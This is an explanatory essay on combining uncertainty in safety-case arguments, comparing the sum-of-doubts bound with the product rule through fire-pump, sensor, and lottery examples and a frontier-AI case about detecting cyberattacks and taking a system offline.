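Nobody can therefore improve on the rule using only the doubts in the premises and the fact that each premise is essential. Any formula that gave a smaller maximum doubt would be wrong for some assessor with coherent beliefs. To get a smaller maximum, the assessor needs more information, usually about how the premises depend on each other.

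The greatest possible doubt in a conclusion doesn't depend on how much the conclusion asserts. From "the motor runs" and "the valve opens" we can infer that both parts work, or we can infer the much weaker conclusion that they are either both working or both broken. Both arguments need both premises, so the greatest possible doubt in each conclusion is 0.30. The weaker conclusion reaches this maximum when the two parts are never broken at the same time. Adams and Levine prove that for any valid argument with consistent premises, all of which are needed, the maximum depends only on the number of premises and the doubts in them.

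The guarantee weakens as uncertain premises are added. If an argument has twenty essential premises, each with a doubt of 0.05, the doubts add up to 1, and the conclusion's probability could be as low as zero. Adams and Levine observe that the arguments in logic textbooks have two, three or four premises, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

### Four ways for a pump to fail

The engineer's three confidences are compatible with any confidence from 0.55 to 0.80 that all three parts work. The right value depends on what could go wrong with the pump and whether the same cause could affect more than one part. The table shows four possibilities, all with confidences of 0.90 in the motor, 0.85 in the power supply and 0.80 in the valve.

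| What could make the parts fail | All three premises true | One false | Two false | Three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfeit part, which can be in only one place | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated wear in each part | 0.612 | 0.329 | 0.056 | 0.003 |
| A lightning strike that ruins everything, or unrelated wear | 0.678 | 0.245 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| Rising water that reaches the valve, then the power supply, then the motor | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

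In the first row, the supplier has admitted that the last delivery included one counterfeit component. There is a 10% chance that it is in the motor, a 15% chance that it is in the power supply, a 20% chance that it is in the valve and a 55% chance that somebody fitted it to another machine. One component can't be in two places, so the doubts are mutually exclusive. Adding them counts nothing twice and gives exactly the doubt in the conclusion.

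If the parts wear independently, the chance that all three work is $0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.612$. More than one part can now be broken at once, so the chance that at least one is broken falls from 0.45 to 0.388.

The lightning row assumes a 5% chance of a strike that destroys all three parts. Without a strike, the parts wear out independently, at rates set so that the overall confidence in each part still matches the engineer's figure. A shared cause like this makes the parts more likely to fail together, so the chance that all three work is higher than if they failed independently.

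The failures overlap most when rising water causes them. The valve is at floor level, the power supply is above it and the motor is higher still. The motor fails only if the power supply has already failed, and the power supply fails only if the valve has. Since the valve has failed whenever either of the other parts has, the doubt about the whole pump equals the doubt about the valve, its least trustworthy part.

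The average number of false premises is 0.45 in every row, but the rows differ in how the failures are spread over the scenarios. A single broken part is enough to stop the water, so spreading the failures out is worse for this pump, even though three broken parts might seem worse than one.

### The product rule and what it assumes

The figure of 0.612 comes from the product rule, which multiplies the confidences. For two premises, the laws of probability say that

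$$P(A \wedge B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A),$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the confidence we would have in $B$ if we knew that $A$ was true. If the premises are independent, learning that $A$ is true doesn't change our confidence in $B$, and we can write $P(A) \times P(B)$. With more premises the same has to hold at every stage, so that learning that any of the earlier premises are true leaves our confidence in the next one unchanged.

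Bloomfield and Rushby argue for multiplying the premises' probabilities even when the premises are not independent. Their reason is that every claim in a sound case must be true, so assessors judging a subclaim implicitly assume that the side-claim is true, and the figure they write down as $P(B)$ is "really" $P(B \mid A)$. If so, multiplying is correct however the premises depend on each other. Adams and Levine describe a related effect in logic. They restrict their theorems to plain factual statements, but note that when an argument contains conditional statements whose probabilities are conditional probabilities, a product of probabilities can sometimes replace a sum of uncertainties.

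The reasoning works if the assessors estimated their confidence in each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, but being convinced that a case is sound doesn't mean they did. In the lightning row, an engineer who learns that the motor and the power supply both work can rule out a lightning strike, and should raise the confidence in the valve from 0.80 to about 0.84. Confidence in the power supply, given a working motor, rises from 0.85 to about 0.89. Multiplying 0.90 by these adjusted figures gives the correct 0.678. If the engineer instead took each figure from that part's own maintenance record, as would be natural, the figures would be unadjusted and their product would be 0.612.

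Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a few pages later that the product calculation assumes independent subclaims, "which may not be so". Their example is a computer that has to keep several tasks from interfering with each other. One subclaim is that no task can take another's processor time, and another is that no task can access another's memory. The same operating system kernel may enforce both properties.

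The sum of doubts is valid whether or not the figures are adjusted. It holds for unadjusted figures however the premises depend on one another. It also holds for adjusted figures, because their product is exact and the sum of doubts never gives a higher confidence than that product.

### Exclusive is not the same as independent

Barrett and colleagues, who applied both calculations to a safety case for frontier AI, describe the sum of doubts incorrectly in two places. They say the probability that at least one premise is false equals the sum of the doubts if the doubts are mutually independent, and is smaller to the extent that the doubts depend on each other. They also list mutual independence as one of the bound's assumptions.

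The second row of the table is a counterexample to the first statement, because the doubts there are independent and the probability that something is broken is 0.388, not 0.45. The sum is exact only if no two premises can be false together, which is a very strong form of dependence. Once we find the counterfeit part in the motor, we know that the valve is genuine, whereas we would learn nothing about the valve from finding a worn motor.

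Logic alone can sometimes rule out overlap between doubts. Suppose someone argues that Tim is at home from the premises "Tim's car is outside or Tim is at home" and "Tim's car is not outside or Tim is at home". For both premises to be false, the car would have to be both outside and not outside. If confidence in the premises is 6/7 and 5/7, the doubts are 1/7 and 2/7, and confidence that Tim is at home is exactly 4/7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an argument of this form, with these numbers, to show that the premises' probabilities can completely determine the conclusion's. Doubt in the subclaims also cannot overlap with doubt in a side-claim that means only "it is not the case that the subclaims are all true and the parent claim is false", because such a side-claim can be false only if all the subclaims are true.

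The derivation never used the supposed assumption of independence. Adding up the doubts counts every bad scenario at least once, whether or not the scenarios have a common cause. This matters because Barrett and colleagues reasonably worry about dependence in their own example, where three functions of an AI developer (monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and taking the system offline) may share a budget, a team and the same research insights. Dependence is a good reason not to multiply the confidences, but the sum of doubts remains an upper bound on the doubt in the conclusion, though it may be much higher than the true doubt. Someone who believed that the rule assumes independence would give it up when the premises are dependent, which is when it is safer than multiplying.

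The mistake is easy to make because the two results are often close. With three premises and a doubt of 0.01 in each, the doubt in the conclusion is 0.03 if the doubts are mutually exclusive and 0.0297 if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that $(1-d)^n$ is nearly $1 - nd$ when $d$ is small, and their tables show the two calculations diverging only as the doubts or the number of premises increase. With five subclaims and a side-claim, each held with 0.99 confidence, both methods give a confidence of 0.94 in the conclusion. At 0.90, the product is 0.53 and the sum of doubts gives 0.40.

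### The product is not a ceiling

In the same 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby expect any good estimate to lie between the figures from the sum of doubts and the product rule. The lower limit is correct, since no coherent estimate can fall below the figure from the sum of doubts. But an estimate can exceed the product, because the probability that all the premises are true can be as high as the confidence in the weakest premise, which is usually higher. Two rows of the table, lightning and rising water, lie above the product.

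Bloomfield and Rushby's kernel example shows how ordinary this is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kernel has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that breaks the protection of both processor time and memory, and that nothing else can break either protection. Confidence in each subclaim is then 0.95. The sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0.90 in the pair and the product gives 0.9025, but the right answer is 0.95, because both protections work unless the kernel has the flaw. An assessor who chose an estimate between 0.90 and 0.9025 would overstate the doubt by a factor of about two.

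Premises about an engineered system often share causes, because the same people write the components, the same tools check them and the same weather affects them. Shared causes usually make the premises positively dependent, meaning that the truth of one makes the others more likely. The chance that two positively dependent premises are both true is always higher than the product of their individual probabilities. The same is true of a longer list if each premise becomes more likely once we learn that the earlier ones are true.

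In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby write the product rule with a "greater than or equal to" sign, which makes the product a lower bound. This fits the kernel much better, but it still isn't true in general. With one counterfeit part in circulation, the pump has a 0.55 chance of working, while the product is 0.612. To use the product as a lower bound, an assessor needs some reason to think that the premises are independent or make each other more likely. Without one, the only lower bound is one minus the sum of the doubts.

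### Premises that the conclusion could do without

So far the argument has needed every premise, but real arguments often contain spare ones. Suppose the claim is that the pump house will have electricity, and there are two reasons to believe it: the mains supply is reliable (doubt 0.10) and the emergency generator will start (doubt 0.20). Either premise is enough by itself. If we include both, the sum-of-doubts rule still gives a correct upper bound, but that bound is 0.30, so adding the generator appears to triple the doubt.

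Adams's remedy was to measure how essential each premise is. Adams and Levine call a set of premises essential if the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises that remain when we take the set away. An essential set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also essential. Each premise then gets a weight, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its degree of essentialness:

$$E(A_i) = \frac{1}{\text{size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains } A_i},$$

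or zero if the premise belongs to no such set. The refined theorem says that

$$P(\neg C) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} E(A_i)\,P(\neg A_i).$$

If the conclusion no longer follows once we remove a particular premise, that premise is a minimal essential set by itself and has a weight of one. If every premise is like this, the bound is the ordinary sum of the doubts. A premise that has no bearing on the conclusion has a weight of zero, so its doubt adds nothing to the bound.

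In the pump house example, the conclusion still follows if we take away either the mains or the generator, but not if we take away both. The only minimal essential set therefore has two members, so each premise has a weight of one half, and the doubt in the conclusion is at most $\tfrac12(0.10) + \tfrac12(0.20) = 0.15$.

This is half the plain sum, but we can find a tighter bound without any theory. The pump house is dark only if both supplies fail, and that can't be more probable than a failure of the mains, which has probability 0.10. Leaving the generator out of the argument gives the same figure. When two premises each suffice, the weighted formula gives the average of their doubts, which is never below the smaller doubt. Adams and Levine show that the smaller doubt is the exact maximum for the doubt in the conclusion here. If the two supplies fail independently, the doubt is only 0.02,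 but neither the original theorem nor the refined one assumes independence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a slightly larger argument, which we can read as another pump example. The conclusion is that the motor runs and at least one of two power supplies is live. The doubt is 1/11 for the motor and 2/11 for each supply. A fourth premise, say that the pump house has a new roof, is irrelevant and has a doubt of 4/11. The doubts in all four premises add up to 9/11, or 5/11 without the roof. Weighting the doubts by one for the motor, one half for each supply and zero for the roof lowers the bound to 3/11, which is the best possible bound given these doubts. Deleting both the roof and one of the power supplies from the plain sum also gives 3/11.

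Weights can improve on deleting premises when an argument can survive some failures but no particular premise is the obvious one to delete. For example, many aircraft carry three copies of a sensor and act on what at least two of them report. Suppose the premises are that sensor 1 works, sensor 2 works and sensor 3 works, with a doubt of 0.10 in each, and the conclusion is that at least two of them work. Deleting one premise leaves two essential premises and a doubt of up to 0.20. But any two of the three premises form a minimal essential set, so each premise has a weight of one half, and the refined bound is 0.15. The doubt reaches this bound if sensors fail only in pairs, with a probability of 0.05 for each pair. If the sensors fail independently, the doubt is 0.028.

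Adams and Levine give the example of a telephone survey in which a thousand people each say they are Democrats, and each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. The conclusion is that more than 900 of them are Democrats. Any 901 of the answers would be enough to prove it, but the doubts in 901 answers add up to about 18, so the ordinary rule is useless here because a probability can't exceed 1. At least 100 answers have to be wrong before the conclusion fails, which gives each premise a weight of 1/100, and the refined bound is $1000 \times 0.02 / 100 = 0.2$. This bound holds because the average number of wrong answers is 20, and if the chance of 100 or more wrong answers were above 20%, the average would have to be above 20.

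A bound of 0.2 is far more doubt than anyone would feel about such a survey. We expect people's mistakes to be independent, and if they are, the chance that 100 people are wrong is negligible. Adams and Levine compare bounds with and without independence to see how much of our confidence in an argument comes from its logic and how much from an unstated assumption of independence. They call some arguments "deceptively deductive" because the conclusion follows from the premises but deserves little confidence unless the errors are independent. One of their examples has ten objects and 45 statements, one for each pair, that the two objects are identical. If the doubt in each statement is 0.10, the doubt that all ten are identical can be as high as 0.5. But if the statements are reports with independent errors, and every possible grouping of the objects was equally likely initially, the doubt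 is at most 0.02 even when each report is right only two times in three.

Weights of this kind are a shortcut and don't always give the tightest bound, as the pump house example showed. Finding the tightest bound is a problem in linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to linear limits. Theodore Hailperin and Nils Nilsson used the same technique to handle premises whose probabilities we know only to within a range, and to find upper limits on confidence as well as lower ones. The plain sum of doubts needs only addition, whereas computing the tightest bounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quickly becomes unmanageable for realistic problems.

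Reducing the doubt in a premise with a large weight lowers the bound more than the same reduction elsewhere, so the weights can also help in deciding where to focus effort. Adams and Levine caution that the weights are not a complete guide, because evidence that settles one premise may change our confidence in others. For example, an engineer who opens the motor and finds it full of water also learns something about the valve.

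## How is doubt carried up a whole argument?

The argument about the fire pump had only one step, but a real safety case has many, and the claim that one step establishes becomes a premise of the step above it. The sum-of-doubts rule extends to such a case because the doubt it gives for a claim can be included in the sum at the next step. The assessor starts at the leaves and works up to the top claim, adding the doubts at each step.

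### From the leaves to the top

Once the assessors have judged the argument sound, they give each leaf a probability, which is $P(C \mid E)$ if the leaf holds evidence. Jon's father, for example, needs the probability that Tim has had no accident, given that the insurer's file lists none. The assessors could weigh the evidence using words such as "high", but they need numbers for the calculation. They also give each assumption a probability, with a reason for it, such as past experience. They can leave out the residual risks, which they have already judged too small to matter, or give them doubts too and see what difference it makes.

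The father may also worry that the file belongs to a different Tim. He can allow for this when he estimates $P(C \mid E)$, or he can make "this is the right Tim's file" a side-claim with its own doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby accept either approach, but doing both would count the same worry twice.

The rest is addition. For a claim with a side-claim $W$ and subclaims $S_1, \dots, S_n$, the assessors calculate

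$$\text{doubt}(\text{parent}) = \min\Big(1,\; \text{doubt}(W) + \text{doubt}(S_1) + \dots + \text{doubt}(S_n)\Big)$$

and repeat this at each step until they reach the top. The result is an upper limit on the doubt they should have. Assurance 2.0 originally allowed five kinds of step: making a claim more precise, replacing it with a claim about something equivalent, splitting it into parts, calculating one quantity from others, and bringing in evidence. The same formula works for all five, because they differ only in how many premises they have and what those premises are about.

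Here is a larger argument about the fire pump, with the doubt in each claim:

- The pump will deliver water at the next fire: 10%
  - The machinery is in working order: 4%
    - The motor runs: 1%
    - The valve opens: 2%
    - Side-claim: no other part can stop the pump: 1%
  - The motor will have power: 4%
    - The mains supply is live: 3%
    - Side-claim: the supply is strong enough to start the motor: 1%
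  - Side-claim: a working pump with power will have water to deliver: 2%

An engineer judged six of these figures directly: 1, 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2%. The other three come from adding. The machinery has a doubt of $1 + 2 + 1 = 4\%$, the power has $3 + 1 = 4\%$, and the top claim has $4 + 4 + 2 = 10\%$. The engineer should therefore be at least 90% confident that the pump will deliver water. The product rule gives

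$$0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 0.904,$$

or 90.4%.

### Why the shape of the tree makes no difference

The engineer could have skipped the intermediate claims and simply added the six leaf doubts. This works for every tree: the doubt calculated for any claim is the sum of the doubts at all the leaves below it, capped at one. (Here "leaves" includes any side-claim that has no argument of its own.)

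We can prove this by induction, starting at the leaves and moving up. For a leaf there is nothing to prove. Now take a claim $X$ with premises $X_1, \dots, X_k$, which include its side-claim, and let $L_i$ be the sum of the leaf doubts below $X_i$. Assume that the result already holds for the premises, so that the doubt calculated for $X_i$ is $\min(1, L_i)$. The doubt calculated for $X$ is then

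$$\min\Big(1,\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \min(1, L_i)\Big) = \min\Big(1,\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i\Big).$$

If any $L_i$ is larger than one, both sides equal one. Otherwise, the inner caps have no effect and the two sides are the same. The result therefore holds for $X$, and repeating this step extends it to the top claim. The same proof with multiplication shows that the product rule gives the product of all the leaf confidences.

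We can also get this result by applying the sum-of-doubts rule once to the whole list of leaves, because every step is deductive and so the leaves jointly entail the top claim. The claims in between help people follow the argument but add no doubt to the total.

Oddly, a clear argument and a muddled one get the same figure if they have the same leaves, and deleting part of an argument improves the figure. If the engineer forgets to ask whether there is water in the tank, and so leaves out the last side-claim, confidence rises from 90% to 92%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the step above the deleted part is no longer deductive, unless that part was redundant, so the argument will need repair. This is a good reply as long as the assessors recheck soundness after each change, since the argument looks better with the omission if they look only at the number. In a note added to the same paper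 in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby say that their newer methods take account of an argument's shape.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report already included a way to account for the strength of individual steps. It lets assessors multiply the confidence calculated for a claim by a factor $f$, which reflects how well the developers have justified the step. A factor of 0.95 has much the same effect as adding a premise with a doubt of 5%. Assessors can also raise a calculated figure, for example because a strong theory supports the step. This is riskier because the leaf doubts don't guarantee the higher figure, so the assessors need a separate reason to believe it.

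### A budget for doubt

Because leaf doubts simply add up, we can also start from the confidence we want and work down. If the doubt in the top claim must not exceed $D$ and there are $n$ leaves, it is enough for each leaf to have a doubt of at most

$$\frac{D}{n}.$$

For the pump, dividing the 10% target equally among six leaves gives each a budget of about 1.7%. The mains supply and two other leaves exceed this, but the other three are far enough under it to offset the excess.

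An equal split of the allowed doubt keeps the strictest requirement on any leaf as mild as possible, because giving one leaf more than its share means giving at least one other less. But an equal split may not be the cheapest. Taking one percentage point of doubt off any leaf takes one point off the total, so it makes sense to remove the points that cost least first. If a $500 test would lower the doubt in the valve from 2% to 1%, and a $5,000 survey would lower the doubt in the mains from 3% to 2%, the engineer should start with the valve.

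Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues assume in *CLARISSA* (2023) that more confidence generally requires more or better evidence, which costs more. Within one argument, they would like confidence to be either roughly equal across all the claims or allocated according to risk. Allocating by risk goes beyond the budget formula, which treats every leaf as equally important.

The more leaves an argument has, the less doubt each one can have. For 95% confidence at the top, each of 20 leaves can have 0.25% doubt, but each of 100 leaves can have only 0.05%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale for converting experts' words into numbers, where "very confident" means 0.99 and "confident" means 0.9. If an expert is "very confident" in every leaf, the argument can have at most five leaves and still guarantee 95% confidence. With 100 such leaves, or ten in which the expert is only "confident", the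 rule doesn't guarantee any confidence in the top claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that predicting an aircraft's safety from a limited number of failure-free hours requires a starting confidence above 0.9. Even with 0.99 confidence in every leaf, the sum of doubts can guarantee a total above 0.9 for at most nine leaves. They concede that it may be hard to reach 0.9 with their rules, and they expect people to make the final decision by considering the whole case.

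### A leaf that serves two branches

The proof about leaf doubts assumed that the argument was a tree, in which each leaf supports only one claim. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that real arguments may not be trees, because the same claim can be a premise in more than one step.

For example, the engineer may have used the same meter to test the motor and the mains supply. The premise "the meter is accurate", with a doubt of 2%, then appears in both the machinery branch and the power branch. Each branch now has a doubt of 6%, and adding step by step gives a total of $6 + 6 + 2 = 14\%$, which counts the doubt about the meter twice. The argument has only seven different leaves, and their doubts add up to 12%. Those seven leaves entail the top claim, so 12% is already a valid upper limit.

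The 14% is a valid upper limit on the doubt, but it makes the case look worse than it needs to. The product rule has the same problem. Counting the meter in both branches multiplies the confidence by 0.98 twice, as though there were two meters with independent faults, and gives 0.868 instead of 0.886. The error can become very large in software, where many branches may rely on the same tool. If 20 branches depend on a compiler with a doubt of 1%, adding step by step adds 20 percentage points of doubt for the compiler instead of one. The safe method is to list all the different leaves and add each one's doubt once.

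Only a shared claim counts as a shared leaf, because doubt belongs to claims rather than to the evidence for them. After reading Tim's insurance file, the father might have 5% doubt about the claim that Tim has had no accident and 1% doubt about the claim that he is insured. These are two leaves, even though both rest on the same file. If part of both doubts is the possibility that the file is forged, the father can make "the file is genuine" a separate premise, reduce the other two doubts to match, and count the possibility of forgery once.

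The same trick works for the operating system kernel, where adding the doubts gave a confidence of 0.90 instead of the correct 0.95. If we make "the kernel has no flaw that breaks both protections" a shared leaf, and have no other doubt about either protection once that claim is true, the doubts sum to 5% and the confidence is 0.95. So an assessor who knows about a common cause can often write it into the argument and keep using simple addition.

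### What happens as arguments grow

To compare the two rules, Bloomfield and Rushby calculated the confidence in a parent claim with one, two, three and five subclaims, plus a side-claim. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from the product rule and the second from the sum of doubts.

| Confidence in each subclaim | Confidence in the side-claim | 1 subclaim | 2 subclaims | 3 subclaims | 5 subclaims |
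|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.55 |

They conclude that a step with many subclaims requires strong confidence in each, and that all the premises need similar levels of confidence. They also say that one weak premise does the most damage when there are many subclaims. The table supports this only if damage is measured as a share of the remaining confidence. When the side-claim falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the absolute loss of confidence under the sum-of-doubts rule is 0.15 however many subclaims there are. Under the product rule, the loss shrinks from about 0.14 with one subclaim to about 0.12 with five.

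Their other experiment stacks steps in four levels. Each step has four premises (three subclaims and a side-claim), and above the lowest level, another step of the same form supports each premise. The confidence at every leaf is 0.99.

| Levels | Leaves | Confidence, product rule | Doubt, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.07 | 1 |

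At the fourth level the doubts add up to 2.56, so the cap applies. Bloomfield and Rushby rounded the product at every level; without rounding, the last two confidences are 0.53 and 0.08. A safety case with 256 leaves isn't especially large, and 0.99 is high confidence in each leaf, yet neither rule leaves much confidence at the top.

The two rules agree closely at the first two levels and then separate. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the agreement by saying that the doubt in each premise is small, but here it is 0.01 at every leaf throughout. What matters is the total. If the leaf doubts are $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and add up to $D$, then

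$$1 - D \;\le\; (1 - d_1)(1 - d_2)\cdots(1 - d_n) \;\le\; 1 - D + \frac{D^2}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the confidence from the sum of doubts before any cap, and the middle is the confidence from the product rule. They differ because the sum counts a scenario with two or more false leaves once for each false leaf. If the leaves are independent, the probability that both leaves in a given pair are false is $d_i d_j$, and these probabilities sum to at most $D^2/2$ over all pairs.

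In the pump argument, $D$ is 0.10, so the two rules can differ by at most 0.005, and they actually differ by about 0.004. With 64 leaves, $D$ is 0.64, so the rules can differ by at most about 0.20, and they actually differ by about 0.17.

The probability that all six premises about the pump are true could be anywhere from 90% to 97%, depending on how their failures overlap, so close agreement between the two figures doesn't mean that both are close to the truth.

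### Seven days to take an AI system offline

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of a safety case for frontier AI. They started from a published template for an "inability" argument, which aims to show that a system isn't capable of causing a particular harm, in this case misuse for cyberattacks.

One branch of the template deals with new kinds of attack. Developers can't test a system for attacks they haven't imagined, so the argument relies on people noticing a new kind of attack and shutting the system down quickly. Barrett and colleagues added a claim that this takes at most seven days. Another part of the branch is the claim that seven days is fast enough, because no novel attack caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection. They invented these details to illustrate the method and don't present the argument as a strong one.

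The seven-day claim has three subclaims: monitoring detects any novel attack within one day, the developers revise the safety case within five days of detection, and the system goes offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false. Each subclaim has two components, a piece of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. The seventh component is a side-claim that the three activities follow each other without delay, because gaps between them could push the total past seven days.

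| Component | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day, given the evidence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Side-claim about the detection evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Revision within five days, given the evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Side-claim about the revision evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Offline within one day, given the evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Side-claim that the shutdown tests reflect real conditions | 0.7 | 0.3 |
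| Side-claim that there are no delays between activities | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The doubts add up to 1.5. The sum of doubts therefore gives a confidence of −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. The product rule gives 0.48 for detection, 0.81 for revision and 0.56 for going offline. Multiplying these by 0.8 for the last side-claim gives about 0.17 for the whole claim. (Bloomfield and Rushby later reread the three activities as a chain in which each depends on the one before.)

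The sum of doubts gives a lower limit of zero here, which means only that these seven figures don't guarantee any confidence in the claim above zero. Barrett and colleagues take the sum to suggest that the confidence is zero.

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, this calculation is premature because the fragment still has two open defeaters. One is a doubt about the monitoring, and the other is based on evidence that staff won't follow the shutdown protocol under pressure. The calculation illustrates the arithmetic but not the whole procedure.

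Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each component would need for the seven-day claim to reach 95%. If all seven have the same confidence $p$, the sum of doubts requires $7p - 6 = 0.95$, so $p$ is 0.99286. The product rule requires $p^7 = 0.95$, so $p$ is 0.99270. Under either rule, each component needs about 99.3% confidence.

The 99.3% figure comes from dividing the 5% doubt budget among seven leaves, so it would be the same for any argument with seven leaves, including one about a fire pump. Barrett and colleagues judge that this confidence will be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the AI fragment, because so much depends on people and organisations and nobody understands frontier systems well. That seems plausible for a claim such as "monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day", but they didn't measure it. The confidences in the table are invented,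 although they propose a way to obtain real ones from a panel of language models.

The fragment is also a small part of the full case. If the full case had 70 leaves, 95% confidence in the top claim would require about 99.93% confidence in each leaf. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method could justify the levels of confidence needed for the most serious harms.

### Using the numbers

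In *Confidence Measures for Assurance Cases in CLARISSA*, Rushby (2022) rules out using these figures for the overall decision about a system. He lists three other uses: tracking the strong and weak parts of an argument, comparing arguments at different levels of rigour, and assessing residual risks. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise stress that the absolute values "carry little significance". One reason they gave in 2022 is that assessors can differ widely in their confidence in the same evidence.

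The simplest use of the rule is to find the weak parts of an argument. In the pump argument, the mains supply accounts for 3 of the 10 percentage points of doubt, so an engineer who wants more confidence should look there, unless something else is cheaper to improve.

Barrett and colleagues used the seven-day claim to show how developers might choose which defeater to investigate first. They supposed that refuting the defeater about monitoring would raise confidence in detection from 0.6 to 0.85. Under the product rule, this raises confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the defeater about the shutdown protocol would raise a different confidence from 0.8 to 0.9, which raises confidence in the seven-day claim only to 0.20, so the monitoring defeater looks like the better one to investigate first.

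In their method, developers should first address defeaters that threaten the argument's logic, then those that would force the biggest changes to the argument or the system. They score each remaining defeater by its effect on confidence, the probability that it is correct, and the effort needed to find out.

The capped sum of doubts would not have helped with this choice, because it gives zero confidence before and after either refutation. The uncapped total falls from 1.5 to 1.25 if the developers refute the monitoring defeater, but only to 1.4 if they refute the other one. Anyone who uses the rule to compare parts of a weak argument should therefore keep the uncapped total and apply the cap only when reporting a probability.

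Comparing two versions of a case takes more care. For example, the low-level requirements at the stricter levels of DO-178C add steps, evidence and leaves. If each new leaf were as doubtful as the old ones, these additions would lower the calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the opposite, because engineers have better theories and methods for verifying two short steps than one long one. With invented numbers, the long step might have a doubt of 8%, while the two short steps have 2% each and the additional evidence has 1%. The total doubt then falls from 8% to 5%. This improvement comes entirely from the assessors' opinion that the short steps are less doubtful. The calculation shows how much that opinion changes confidence in the top claim, but it doesn't test whether the opinion is right.

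Bloomfield and Rushby defend such comparisons by saying that the reasons for the low figures "apply uniformly", but this isn't always true. Suppose one version of an argument has three leaves, each with a doubt of 2% and each about an unrelated part of the system. The sum is 6%, and the chance that at least one leaf is false is only slightly lower. Another version has four leaves with a doubt of 2% each, but they can only be false together, from a single cause. The sum is 8%, yet the chance that any of them is false is only 2%. Ranking the versions by their sums would favour the first, even though it is more likely to contain a false leaf. Comparisons are safer when the versions share most of their leaves, because the doubts in each version are then likely to overlap to a similar degree.

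Software can add up the doubts in a large case. Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas developed the Clarissa tools for Assurance 2.0 and built them on ASCE, Adelard's existing program for writing safety cases. The combined tool, Clarissa/ASCE, has a confidence plugin. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a user enters the confidence in each piece of evidence and chooses either the product rule or the sum of doubts. The plugin then calculates a figure for every claim and colours the claims, for instance red, amber and green, according to thresholds the user sets. Varadarajan and colleagues favour the sum of doubts because it is conservative and needs only weak assumptions.

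The user can also overrule the plugin. Strictly, a claim with an open defeater should have zero confidence, and so should everything above it. That is correct for a finished case but not very informative to people still writing one. The tool therefore lets them leave the claim's confidence unchanged, set it to zero, or choose a value in between, so that they can see how far the problem would spread.

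Unless a user steps in, doubt never decreases on the way up, so with one set of thresholds the colours can only stay the same or get worse towards the top. Take the four-level tree with 0.99 at every leaf, and let green mean at least 0.95 and red mean below 0.80. The leaves and the claims directly above them are green, the next level is amber, and everything higher is red. A red top claim can therefore come from one very doubtful leaf or from hundreds of good ones. The user can find out which by following the colours down. A single red path leads to a bad leaf, while colours that improve evenly in every branch show that the top claim is red because the argument is large.

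## Can an argument be judged sound when its doubts add up to a large number?

Suppose a safety case rests on 100 premises. The assessors have checked that the argument is valid, dealt with every defeater, and accepted each premise with a confidence of 0.99. Under Assurance 2.0, they can call the argument sound. But the 100 doubts of 0.01 add up to 1, so the sum-of-doubts rule does not guarantee any confidence in the top claim. The product rule gives $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, which is too low to justify putting a system into service.

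The assessors accept every premise and can see that the conclusion follows, so it seems odd to tell them they have no reason to accept it. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1960s, mostly using examples about a lottery and a book.

### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. A fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, so each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. If 0.99 is high enough for us to accept a claim, we should accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 100. If we may also combine the claims we accept, we should accept that every ticket will lose. But we know that one will win. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't help, because a lottery with 1,000 tickets leads to the same contradiction.

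Only one ticket can win, so the doubts are mutually exclusive, and their sum, 1, is exactly the doubt that all 100 tickets will lose.

In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but reasonably admits in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. If the book makes 100 statements, each with an independent 0.99 chance of being true, there is a 63% chance that at least one is false. So the author believes each statement and also believes that they aren't all true. Unlike the lottery player, the author can't be sure that anything is wrong, because there is a 37% chance that the book has no mistakes.

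A safety case can contain a version of the lottery paradox. If a supplier admits that one of the 100 parts in a machine is counterfeit, each part is 99% likely to be genuine, but the claim that they are all genuine is certainly false. Assurance 2.0 handles this easily because it treats the supplier's admission as a defeater, and the assessment stops until somebody finds the counterfeit part.

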